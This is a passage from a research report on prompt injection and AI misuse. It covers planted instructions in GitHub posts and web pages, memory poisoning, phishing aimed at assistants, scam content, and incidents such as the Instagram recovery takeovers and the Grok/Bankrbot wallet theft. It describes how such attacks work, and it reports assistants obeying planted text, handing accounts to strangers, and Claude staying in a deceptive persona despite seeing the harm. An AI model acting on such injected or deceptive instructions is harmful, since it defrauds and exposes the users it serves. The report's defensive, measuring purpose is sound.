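Many of the other attackers chose their targets carefully. More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent run by the targeted project, and 19 targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases the text named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the writer must have read how the project had set up the agent.

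It is less clear how many of these people were criminals. Six attacks would have sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several of the targeted projects pay bug bounties. The median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, whereas one might expect a thief to use a new one. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because the services can receive real secrets and the project can't tell a tester from a thief.

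The team also read the front pages of the two million most popular projects and found four attacks, consisting of two texts and a copy of each. One text was an instruction for visitors' assistants to buy a certain kind of token. The project's lead developer had put it there, so warning users to trust only a project's official pages would not have helped.

When the researchers checked on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Some others had closed the report, but agents that visit the page later can still read it.

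### Why 987 alarms were false

The classifying model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks when people took over the review. The reviewers agreed with 32 of these labels. They judged that 830 items were not relevant finds, 101 were projects' notes to their own agents, and 56 steered or restricted an agent without attacking anyone.

The model did badly mainly because it lacked context. It received the title, the hidden text and a few facts such as the project's name, but not the visible part of the post or the author's history. Whether a text is an attack depends on who wrote it and whose agent will read it. A project that tells its own agent to skip a step is configuring it, but an outsider who writes much the same words to that agent may be trying to get something past a security check. The reviewers also left out people who were testing their own systems, and such a test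 can look exactly like a real attack.

The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. The 987 false alarms amount to only about one in 145,000 of the items searched, which would be an excellent error rate for most purposes. But real attacks were more than twenty times rarer than false alarms, so nearly every alarm was false. A company that published its raw alarms as a count of attacks would have overstated the number more than twentyfold.

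The model also made the opposite error, filing 11 of the 43 confirmed attacks under harmless steering. People found these only because they read every item the models had not already discarded. Nobody read the discarded items, so the true number of attacks could be higher.

### Replaying the GitHub attacks

Nakibly and Babo then gave all 43 attacks to five current models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model acted as the targeted agent, with simulated tools that recorded what it tried to do. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out eight of the attacks (19%), one only in part. The other four models carried out none. Luna did nothing harmful when given the same posts without the hidden text, so the hidden text caused the harmful actions.

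Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, but none of the 16 side jobs. Eleven of the side jobs used the same bait, and leaving out all 16 raises Luna's rate to 30%. That rate matters because a project that runs an agent on every new bug report has good reason to pick a small, cheap model.

Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer at all in 22 of the 43 runs, so the attack failed but the bug report also went unsorted. The researchers collected only one response per model for each attack and wrote the agents' instructions themselves instead of copying each project's. The replay therefore shows that some of these attacks could work on a current model, but not whether any worked on its real target.

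### Memories planted by marketers

Several security companies have reported finding planted instructions without giving a figure for how much they searched, so their reports can show that a practice exists and who uses it, but not how common it is.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants that appeared in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant favourable memories in people's assistants. Some news reports wrongly give the number of companies as 50. The companies were all real businesses, not criminals, in fields including finance, health, law and food, and one sold security products.

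Memory poisoning has occurred outside the laboratory. When visitors to a company's website clicked a button offering an AI summary of the page, their own assistant opened with a prompt the company had written. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to rely on in future. The most aggressive versions were written to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory.

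Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, this request arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own. Even a model that perfectly followed the ranking of system, operator, user and tool instructions would be right, by those rules, to store the memory. The user has approved the request without reading it.

The success of memory poisoning varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft reports that several earlier cases no longer worked on its own Copilot. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed as a result. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned assistant's advice, are invented. The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues can't supply these figures, because its assistant received the seller's text during the conversation and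 its shoppers were simulated.

Microsoft's researchers traced the buttons to free, ready-made tools advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. A marketing department can use them without knowing anything about prompt injection, and may not think of this as an attack. The consequences may also go beyond advertising, because many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there the same way.

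Most assistants have a settings page that lists stored memories, including these, but few users would have a reason to check it after clicking a button for a summary.

### Phishing mail with two readers

In October 2026 the e-mail security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the visible part of the message was an ordinary lure with a password-protected attachment, which would have led to stolen credentials or malicious software. The hidden part was written for the AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it in a summary as legitimate or urgent, prompting the recipient to return to it.

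The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. The false warnings that Permiso and others had demonstrated in Copilot and Gemini work in a similar way. A phisher loses almost nothing by adding the hidden text, because the message still works on people who read their mail themselves.

Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was, and the report includes no case in which an assistant followed the hidden instructions. Its other examples include an invoice e-mail with hidden text telling the AI to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change would have sent the next payment to the attacker. Barracuda had been reporting such e-mails for over a year by then, and its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already mentioned malicious prompts inside harmless-looking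 e-mails.

Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports a much larger number from the same company, more than a million phishing e-mails with hidden text. The text was harmless filler, meant to make a filter judge the whole message as innocent. It contained no instructions for an assistant, so these messages don't belong in a count of planted instructions, although the filters they try to fool now include AI systems.

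### Scam pages written for AI

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described in detail a scam advertisement and twelve other cases from the web, including some of the clearest attempts at fraud. The advertisement was for "military" glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade the advertising platform's AI checker to approve the advertisement, which would then have been used to defraud shoppers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working checker.

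Several other pages contained instructions for a visitor's agent to take out a paid subscription, make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A fake site for a betting company had a visible message for AI systems at the foot of the page, which claimed that the site was the company's only official one.

The most common purpose in the company's data was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%). Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, promotion of malicious or misleading sites 8.1% and unauthorised payments 6.2%. Without the number of pages behind these percentages, a reader can't tell whether 6.2% means a handful of pages or hundreds.

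Unit 42 ranks severity by the action requested, so it rates a single line instructing an AI to delete its database as critical. Google found mostly pranks and experiments in similar text. These judgements are compatible because Unit 42 considers the damage if an agent obeyed, while Google considers how likely that is. The severity labels alone would give readers a much more alarming picture of the web than Google's findings do.

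### False answers that contain no instruction

A scammer can also get false information into an assistant's answer without giving the assistant any instructions, by publishing it where the assistant is likely to look.

In September 2026 Israeli researchers described a campaign they called "Dark Sourcery". People who asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI search for a company's telephone number could get the number of a fake call centre. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the scammers impersonated businesses including airlines, travel platforms and banks, and shows a fake Lufthansa call centre. The scammers adapted their content so that the models would select it over other sources and present it as a reliable answer, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы*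 (2026).

The security company Aurascape had earlier reported much the same trick against Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Gizmodo points out that con artists have planted fake customer service numbers in ordinary Google results for years. A chatbot user, however, may see a single number, stated confidently, instead of a page of competing links.

In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's results, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). Baba Aissa (2026), in *ChatGPT empoisonné*, attributes one group of them partly to the disappearance of a well-known brand whose shop scammers had cloned. With the real site gone, the copies had less competition.

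In a November test, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy them and which regional websites they have. It counted sites as risky if they impersonated a retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knock-offs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

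Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky shop. The rate for everyday shopping questions is probably lower, because Podqi asked for shops' addresses and some kinds of question, such as those about regional websites, produced more risky answers. The results were worst for small brands, presumably because there is less genuine material about them to outweigh the fake.

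Some of these sites may not have been built to fool an AI. A fake shop made for human searchers can end up in a chatbot's answer by accident, and Podqi's figures don't separate the two kinds of site.

### Is this the same problem?

It makes sense to treat false content and planted instructions together. Both are crafted inputs when someone writes them to turn an assistant against its user. In both cases, an outsider puts text where the assistant will find it, and the user believes the result because it comes from the assistant. A user who calls a fake bank loses the same money whether the assistant followed a planted instruction or repeated false content.

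Technically, though, prompt injection and repeating a scammer's telephone number are different failures. Prompt injection works because the model mistakes data for a command. An assistant that repeats the number has correctly treated the page as a source of information but misjudged whether the information is true. A model that never followed instructions in web pages would still repeat the fake Lufthansa number, and one that was excellent at judging sources could still follow an instruction in an email to forward a mailbox to a stranger.

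Some cases combine a command with a claim. The fake betting site made a false claim about itself and asked AI systems to act on it in the same few words. Much of the promotional text that Khodayari and colleagues found would need little rewriting to remove the command and leave only the promotional claim. A marketer or scammer who finds that models have learned to ignore commands can therefore switch to claims, which filters that look for commands won't detect.

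For spam and fraud, false content may already be a larger problem than planted instructions. It appeared in 4% to 15% of the answers in Podqi's test, while planted instructions of every kind appeared on 8 web pages in a million, and the better models almost always ignored them. These rates measure different things, and Podqi chose its questions to find problems, but the gap is very wide. For covert data gathering, planted instructions are the larger problem, because a false statement on a web page can't by itself make an assistant send anyone's mail to an attacker.

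### What the searches could not find

Google reports that most attempts were crude, but this is partly a result of its keyword search, since a skilled attacker has every reason to avoid well-known wording. The search would probably have missed an e-mail like the one used in EchoLeak, which looked like normal business correspondence. Google's finding is good evidence that crude attempts are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

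Both web studies also miss text inside images, and a phrase list compiled mainly from English sources will miss instructions in most other languages. A site can show its instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and give everyone else, including an archive's crawler, a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

Keyword searches on GitHub return many false matches. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of posts for 3,721 phrases, and after they removed the obvious noise, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false. Programmers often discuss prompt injection, and phrases like "new instructions" are also ordinary English. Searching for hidden text avoids this problem but misses attacks written in visible text. The team's coverage of comments was also limited, because the archive they used for comments now records only a small part of GitHub's activity.

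Security companies see data that web archives don't contain, especially email. But they see only their own customers' traffic, and mainly what their detectors recognise. The GitHub result also shows that alarms nobody has checked by hand can far outnumber real attacks.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of any published count of planted instructions per million e-mails. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Superhuman flaw all began with a message to the victim's inbox, where a stranger can choose the target and the assistant can reach private data. Microsoft came closest to such a count with a study of 60 days of traffic, but its researchers looked only at links to AI assistants and did not report how many they had examined. Only Microsoft, Google or another company that handles mail on that scale could produce the count, because outsiders can't search other people's inboxes.

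## Documented cases of abuse

Finding a planted instruction does not show that it hurt anyone, but in a handful of incidents from 2025 and 2026, people lost accounts, money or passwords, or caught a supplier trying to collect data through their AI agent. Most explanations of these incidents come from the companies involved, and outsiders dispute the company's explanation of the largest one.

### Strangers in Instagram accounts

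In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that it said would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and usually respond in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could change settings and reset passwords on Facebook, and Meta planned to add these functions on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

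Strangers used Meta's AI assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They asked it for help with an account, gave their own e-mail address and received a link to reset the owner's password. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company discovered this on May 31. Meta's report to Maine, included in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), gives April 17 as the start date and 20,225 as the number of people affected, 30 of them in Maine.

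That is an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days. The takeovers may have been concentrated towards the end, when the method was spreading among hackers, and may also have begun before April 17. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that people on the messaging app Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March.

This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the total as "at least 20,225 people", but Meta's letter to Nebraska describes the state's figure of 37 as an upper bound, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caution to the total. Meta counted people if someone had reset their password through the tool, they did not use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent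 to a phone), and an intruder had probably entered the account. In some of these cases the person who logged in may have been the owner.

The count of 20,225 also excludes people whose accounts were targeted but had two-factor authentication. Attackers could trigger a password reset on these accounts but could not get into them, as Engadget explained in a correction. The resets still alarmed the owners and perhaps gave them some trouble logging in.

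### What the account holders lost

An intruder could read the owner's private messages and see their date of birth, contact details and linked accounts. Meta says it does not know what personal information, if any, the intruders looked at. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* quotes one victim, the security researcher Jane Wong, as saying, "The password got changed without my knowledge".

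Some hackers wanted attention. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the White House account, which had been dormant since 2017, but disputed that the hacker had used the support assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Both accounts were hacked on the weekend when instructions for the method were circulating. The timing suggests that the hackers used the assistant but doesn't prove it for either account.

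Other hackers stole short usernames, such as common first names, to sell to collectors, who pay thousands of dollars for them. The hackers advertised the stolen names on Telegram and claimed to have taken names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. This figure comes from the sellers, so it is closer to an asking price than to a measured loss.

Getting an account back could be difficult too. Users told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

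### Meta's repairs

Meta says it switched off the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on May 31, the day it discovered the problem. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on June 1 that the issue was resolved. On June 2, however, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web.

These claims may not contradict each other. An owner who seldom opens Instagram could have discovered an old theft on June 2, and people who sell stolen accounts have a reason to say they can still get more. But Meta was also judging its own fix, and nobody has published an independent test of it.

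Meta required everyone who might be affected to pass a security check and choose a new password. It dated its formal notices to users June 19, almost three weeks after the discovery, and told Maine that it was not offering identity theft protection. Before bringing the tool back, Meta promised to fix the e-mail check and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

The assistant's launch post also described an AI system for catching this kind of theft. In early tests, that system had stopped a takeover by flagging the combination of a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits. Meta planned to introduce such systems over several years, so this one may not have been running on Instagram in April.

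### Was the chatbot tricked?

Meta told Nebraska that the AI support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, which it said kept the system from comparing the e-mail address in the request with the one on the account.

Several outsiders instead describe a chatbot that is easy to fool. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help and as open to persuasion as human support staff. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, expects that Meta has blocked this tactic but argues that many others exist and "cannot be blocked as a class". He concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job.

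The published evidence fits Meta's version somewhat better. In the videos that hackers shared, the assistant complies with a simple request, without repeated pressure or arguments for breaking a rule. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed the decision to connect a chatbot to the whole account recovery process. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* calls the assistant a confused deputy because it had the authority to change accounts but could not identify who was asking.

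Still, "functioned as intended" is generous. If Meta is right, it intended the assistant to act on a stranger's word and relied entirely on another component to catch impostors. Malwarebytes also reports that attackers succeeded even where the system demanded extra proof of identity, apparently by faking it. A failure to compare e-mail addresses would not explain those cases. Meta's letter includes neither the assistant's system prompt nor any of the conversations, so outsiders can't check whether the assistant broke a rule about identity.

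The answer matters most for choosing a fix. If the only fault was a missing check, ordinary software can supply it, as with the support chatbots that De Ceukelaire attacked. Schneier is right that nobody can block all persuasion, but Meta doesn't need to do that to protect this one action.

But some honest users need to do what the check forbids. A person who has lost access to an old mailbox can't use a link sent there, and replacing a lost e-mail address was among the tasks Meta gave the assistant, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. Someone then has to weigh other evidence that this person owns the account. If a chatbot does this, persuasion can again affect the decision, and Schneier's objection applies in full.

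Whether the attack is labeled prompt injection also affects the statistics, and possibly liability. The hackers' requests were crafted inputs, but there is no public evidence that they overrode any instructions from Meta, as direct prompt injection would. Counting all 20,225 people as victims of prompt injection would make it look far more damaging than it does in the other documented cases.

The Next Web argues that human staff would have verified the caller's identity. Often they would, but the same article mentions thieves who bribe phone company employees for usernames, and con artists were fooling help desks long before chatbots existed. The bigger difference is scale. A thief who fools one employee gets one account and may meet a more careful employee next time, whereas this system spent six weeks making the same mistake for anyone who found it.

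### Grok, Bankrbot and the $150,000 wallet

In May 2026, someone stole cryptocurrency by getting one company's AI to give orders to another's. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people's posts on X. Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing posts to it on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Nobody at xAI managed this wallet. Bankr explained that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and in this case a chatbot that answers strangers wrote the account's replies.

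BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how an attacker gave the wallet a Bankr membership, which unlocked full transfer powers, and then got Grok to post what amounted to a payment order. Bankrbot treated it as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens. The attacker quickly sold them, and the X profile behind the attack disappeared within minutes.

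Each system behaved much as it normally does. Grok replied to a stranger, and Bankrbot acted on a post from the account that controlled the wallet. The stranger had no authority over the wallet, but Bankrbot treated the same words as authorized once Grok had posted them. An engineer who tested either product alone could easily have missed this problem.

Bankr had foreseen this. Its founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain, but the safeguard was lost when the team rewrote the software. Bankr has since restored the safeguard in a stricter form and added optional protections, including a setting that stops replies on X from triggering any action.

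Bankr describes the attack as a prompt injection that got Grok to issue an instruction, which places the weakness in another company's model. But Bankr also admits that its own agent once had a simple rule that would have stopped the theft. Meta, by contrast, blamed ordinary code and said its AI was not at fault. Both companies could have prevented the losses without making any model harder to manipulate.

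### How much came back

Estimates of the loss vary. BeInCrypto puts the theft at roughly $150,000 and the value of the tokens at the time of the transfer at about $174,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists about $200,000. The number of tokens is not in doubt, but the price of a small cryptocurrency can change a lot in a day, and selling three billion tokens may itself lower the price.

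0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had been returned. The remaining 20% is worth about $30,000 at the lowest valuation. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* mentions reports that the attacker was keeping some of the tokens as an informal bug bounty. 0xDeployer said Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community.

A group called the DRB Task Force disputes that friendly version and calls the whole affair theft. It says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If that is right, the recovery is weak evidence that future victims would get their money back, because it depended on the thief being careless about his identity. CryptoSlate points out that the money came back through negotiation afterward, and that a limit on transfers could have kept most of it from leaving.

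### Lobstar Wilde's lost memory

In February 2026, three months before the Grok theft, another agent with a crypto wallet, Lobstar Wilde, made a costly transfer. Its builder says the agent had lost some of its memory and acted on incomplete information, and does not attribute the transfer to injection.

A public record of crypto transfers shows that tokens moved from one wallet to another, but not whether the agent sent them because of prompt injection or lost memory. The evidence for that is in the agent's logs and conversations, for which outsiders mostly have to rely on the builder. A builder may prefer either explanation, since injection makes the agent look like the victim of a crime and lost memory sounds like a fault that an engineer can repair.

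If the builder is right, even a perfect defence against planted instructions would not have helped in the Lobstar Wilde case. A cap on payment size could have limited the damage in both cases, whatever the cause.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions for agents

In the next case, the text came from the user's own supplier. The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud offers a program that customers or their AI agents can use to manage rented servers and databases. In the week of November 30, 2026, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro reported that after about an hour of normal use, some of his agent's requests began returning a long English text addressed to the agent instead of answers.

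The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the text. Some of it concerned the user, such as the computer's login name, the e-mail address attached to his code and the online location of the project's code. The rest concerned the agent: its name and model, current task, instructions and limits, and available tools. The developer pointed out that his requests required none of this information.

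Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that the text was its own and described it as a security measure. A user's agent had been making requests at a high rate, which triggered a rule against automated abuse. The questions were meant to help separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use. The company said it would use the details only for security. It also promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop sending such measures as prompts.

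The explanation doesn't fully account for what the developer saw. He got the same text in reply to a single request, as long as the request was labelled as coming from Alibaba's official program. His hour of heavier use may have already flagged him, but the published evidence doesn't settle this. His checks pointed to Alibaba's service as the source, and the company's statement confirmed it. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, so it is unclear how many customers received the text.

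The case documents an attempt, but there is no evidence that Alibaba obtained any data this way. The developer supplied nothing, and the company has not said whether any other agent supplied data.

Even as a security measure, the method was a poor choice. A customer running an honest agent might have revealed a lot of information, while someone abusing the service could have had the agent lie or ignore the questions. Alibaba could also have blocked the requests and asked the customer directly, so that the customer would have known about the questions and could have refused to answer.

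Khodayari and colleagues found that text planted on web pages is also often meant to identify bots. Most people who visit a web page with an agent have no particular reason to trust the page's owner, but Alibaba's customers had installed the company's program and were paying for the service. An agent that treats text from an official tool as safer than text from the open web would have been more likely to answer.

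### Malware that put assistants to work

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool that many programmers use to build software. Developers who installed one of them also installed malware that searched for passwords and access keys. If the malware found an AI coding assistant on the machine, it instructed the assistant to help with the search.

The stolen material ended up in public GitHub repositories, where other people could also find it. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different credentials in more than a thousand of these repositories. Many were keys to GitHub accounts, which can give whoever holds them access to private code.

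The malware also collected credentials without the assistants' help, and not every victim had an assistant installed. An attacker who can already run programs on someone's computer can find the passwords without an AI. The assistant helps by looking through unfamiliar files and judging which are worth taking. Without it, the attacker has to predict where people keep things.

The malware ran on the developer's machine and started the assistant as the developer would have, so the request appeared to come from the user, as it did with the marketers' memory buttons. An assistant in this position can judge the request only by its content, and a careful developer might also ask it to search for exposed passwords.

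### How a case gets onto the record

Each of these incidents became known partly because someone was indiscreet or unusually attentive. The Instagram thieves posted videos of their method. The Grok theft took place in posts on X and left a public trail of transfers. The Nx malware put what it stole where anyone could see it. ZengLeiPro read the text his agent had received and wrote about it on a forum.

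According to Krebs on Security, word of the Instagram method began to spread across several Telegram channels on May 31, the same day Meta gives for its discovery. Meta has not explained what alerted it, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the takeovers had by then been going on for more than six weeks on the company's own systems, and they could well have continued for longer if the thieves had kept quiet.

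Attacks that victims don't notice are the least likely to be documented. People notice when they lose a username or their wallet is emptied. They may never find out that their assistant has sent a copy of their mail to a stranger, as Radware's ShadowLeak demonstration showed. The documented cases are therefore mostly thefts that victims noticed, and the small number of covert data gathering cases among them is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

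Reporting rules also skew which cases become public. The 20,225 figure is public because Meta notified state authorities of a breach involving personal data. When an assistant recommends a fake shop or repeats a scammer's phone number, there is usually no breach of anyone's records, and the person who lost money may blame the shop and never mention the assistant.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps and add others. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Grok theft uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" six times in four sentences, which is honest, since the editors were working from other people's reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects such cases automatically from the news. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* consists largely of text labelled as AI-generated, and it gives the value of the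 same tokens as $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000 to $180,000 in another. As with the Remoteli.io entry, the number of reports overstates the evidence, because much of the detail comes from Bankr's statements and the traces on X and the blockchain.

Counting entries is also a poor way to measure harm. The Instagram takeovers and the Grok theft would each count as one incident, although the first affected up to 20,225 people and the second emptied one wallet. The Instagram count also can't be turned into a failure rate, because neither Meta's letter nor the Maine listing includes the number of recovery requests the assistant handled in those 44 days.

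The Instagram takeovers show that a large company gave an assistant power over accounts without a working check on who was asking, and that thousands of people were probably harmed as a result. Documented cases are much less useful for judging whether abuse is increasing. Operators are giving agents more power over accounts and money, and more journalists and researchers are looking for failures, so the number of reported cases would probably rise even if attackers tried no harder than before.

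## What AI companies report about users who misuse assistants

Account holders can also use an assistant against other people, and they don't need to hide their instructions because they type them directly. Their targets never see the conversation, so the public learns about such misuse mainly from providers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on accounts they have banned for fraud, spying, propaganda and hacking. Google's threat researchers reported in May 2026 on state-sponsored groups that use AI, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring*.

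### How providers find misuse

AI companies use automated systems to scan for forbidden use, and their investigators examine suspicious accounts and look for others connected to them. Anthropic used both methods to find 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Companies also get tips from outside. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a Cambodian scam network, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a user who was writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50.

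A single request is often not enough to identify misuse. Someone who wants a love letter translated into Japanese may be in love, but an account used all day to translate such letters, and also to keep a list of staff fines, probably belongs to a scam business.

Careless users are easier to identify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation. Published cases probably under-represent people who keep such details to themselves.

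### Scams from Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that was probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network ran several frauds at once. Some members flirted with targets under false names and then offered them investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others promised gambling bonuses that targets had to pay to unlock, or posed as police and demanded fines for invented crimes.

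The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for these schemes and to generate images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also used it for office work, such as drafting announcements and translating messages between staff, and kept records of employees' debts and wage deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the users may have been trafficking victims.

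The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify the losses, and scammers may well exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how long they were active before it banned them.

OpenAI had previously reported similar operations from Cambodia. Its *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated short comments between Urdu and English for a fake job offer, in which victims pay to access earnings that don't exist. The accounts in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) did much the same in Japanese, Chinese and English. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later group that targeted young men in Indonesia with a fake dating agency, using both manual prompting and an automated chatbot. Robbie (2026) reports on another group that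 posed as law firms and charged bogus fees to people who had already lost money to fraud.

### Google's lawsuit over a phishing kit

In June 2026 Google sued a group in China that it calls the Outsider Enterprise. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group sells a phishing kit for as little as $88 a week, with more than 290 templates that imitate trusted institutions. Google counted 1.59 million fraudulent web addresses in five months and 2.5 million text messages to Android users in two weeks. Some texts warned of problems with a brokerage account, while others promised rewards from a phone company.

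The complaint, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, says the group encouraged its customers to have Gemini write the code for an empty website, which they then pasted into the kit to make a working fake. The requests looked like ordinary questions about web design. Some reports say the group used Gemini to send the texts, but a separate part of the group supplied the tools for sending them in bulk. The 2.5 million messages therefore reflect the size of the whole operation, not how much of it depended on Gemini. Google hasn't said how many of the 9,000 fake sites contained code written by Gemini.

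Estimates of the harm also differ widely. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* mentions losses "in the millions" and hundreds of thousands of victims. The FBI attributes 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses to the kit since July 2023. That was months before Google released Gemini, so the kit's sellers were evidently already operating without it.

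The complaint says that the scammers used Gemini, but 9to5Google noticed that Google's public post never does. The post mentions criminals' use of AI without identifying the company that made it.

### AkiraBot

AkiraBot was a program that posted advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. The advertised service promised a higher ranking in Google's search results for about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the service a scam.

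SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* describes a bot that targeted more than 420,000 websites and spammed at least 80,000 of them. For each target, the bot copied text from the website and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a marketing message that mentioned the business. Every message was different, so a filter that looks for repeated text would probably miss them. In 2023, spam for the service the bot advertised had followed a fixed template.

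The model did only a small part of the work. The security company SentinelOne describes far more effort spent on defeating CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep bots out, and on disguising the traffic's source. SentinelOne, not OpenAI, exposed the campaign, and OpenAI then disabled the bot's access. The oldest files date from September 2024 and the success count comes from January 2025 logs, so the bot had been using OpenAI's service for months.

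### A dating service staffed by Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that an app studio in China was using Claude to run invented members on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users who used up their message quota had to buy in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to take the video calls that Claude couldn't.

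Anthropic says the studio's system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the payments were visible from inside a conversation. In a few of the sampled conversations, however, including some in which a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### Tools for watching people

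Most of the fraudsters wanted text, while users who worked for governments often wanted software or help designing it. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. IT Brew (2025) reports that such users sought help designing and advertising these tools, but had not put the monitoring into practice.

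OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", download their videos and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but no ideas on how to collect it. Chinese government bodies had earlier asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that accounts probably from China also requested information about US persons and the locations of federal buildings.

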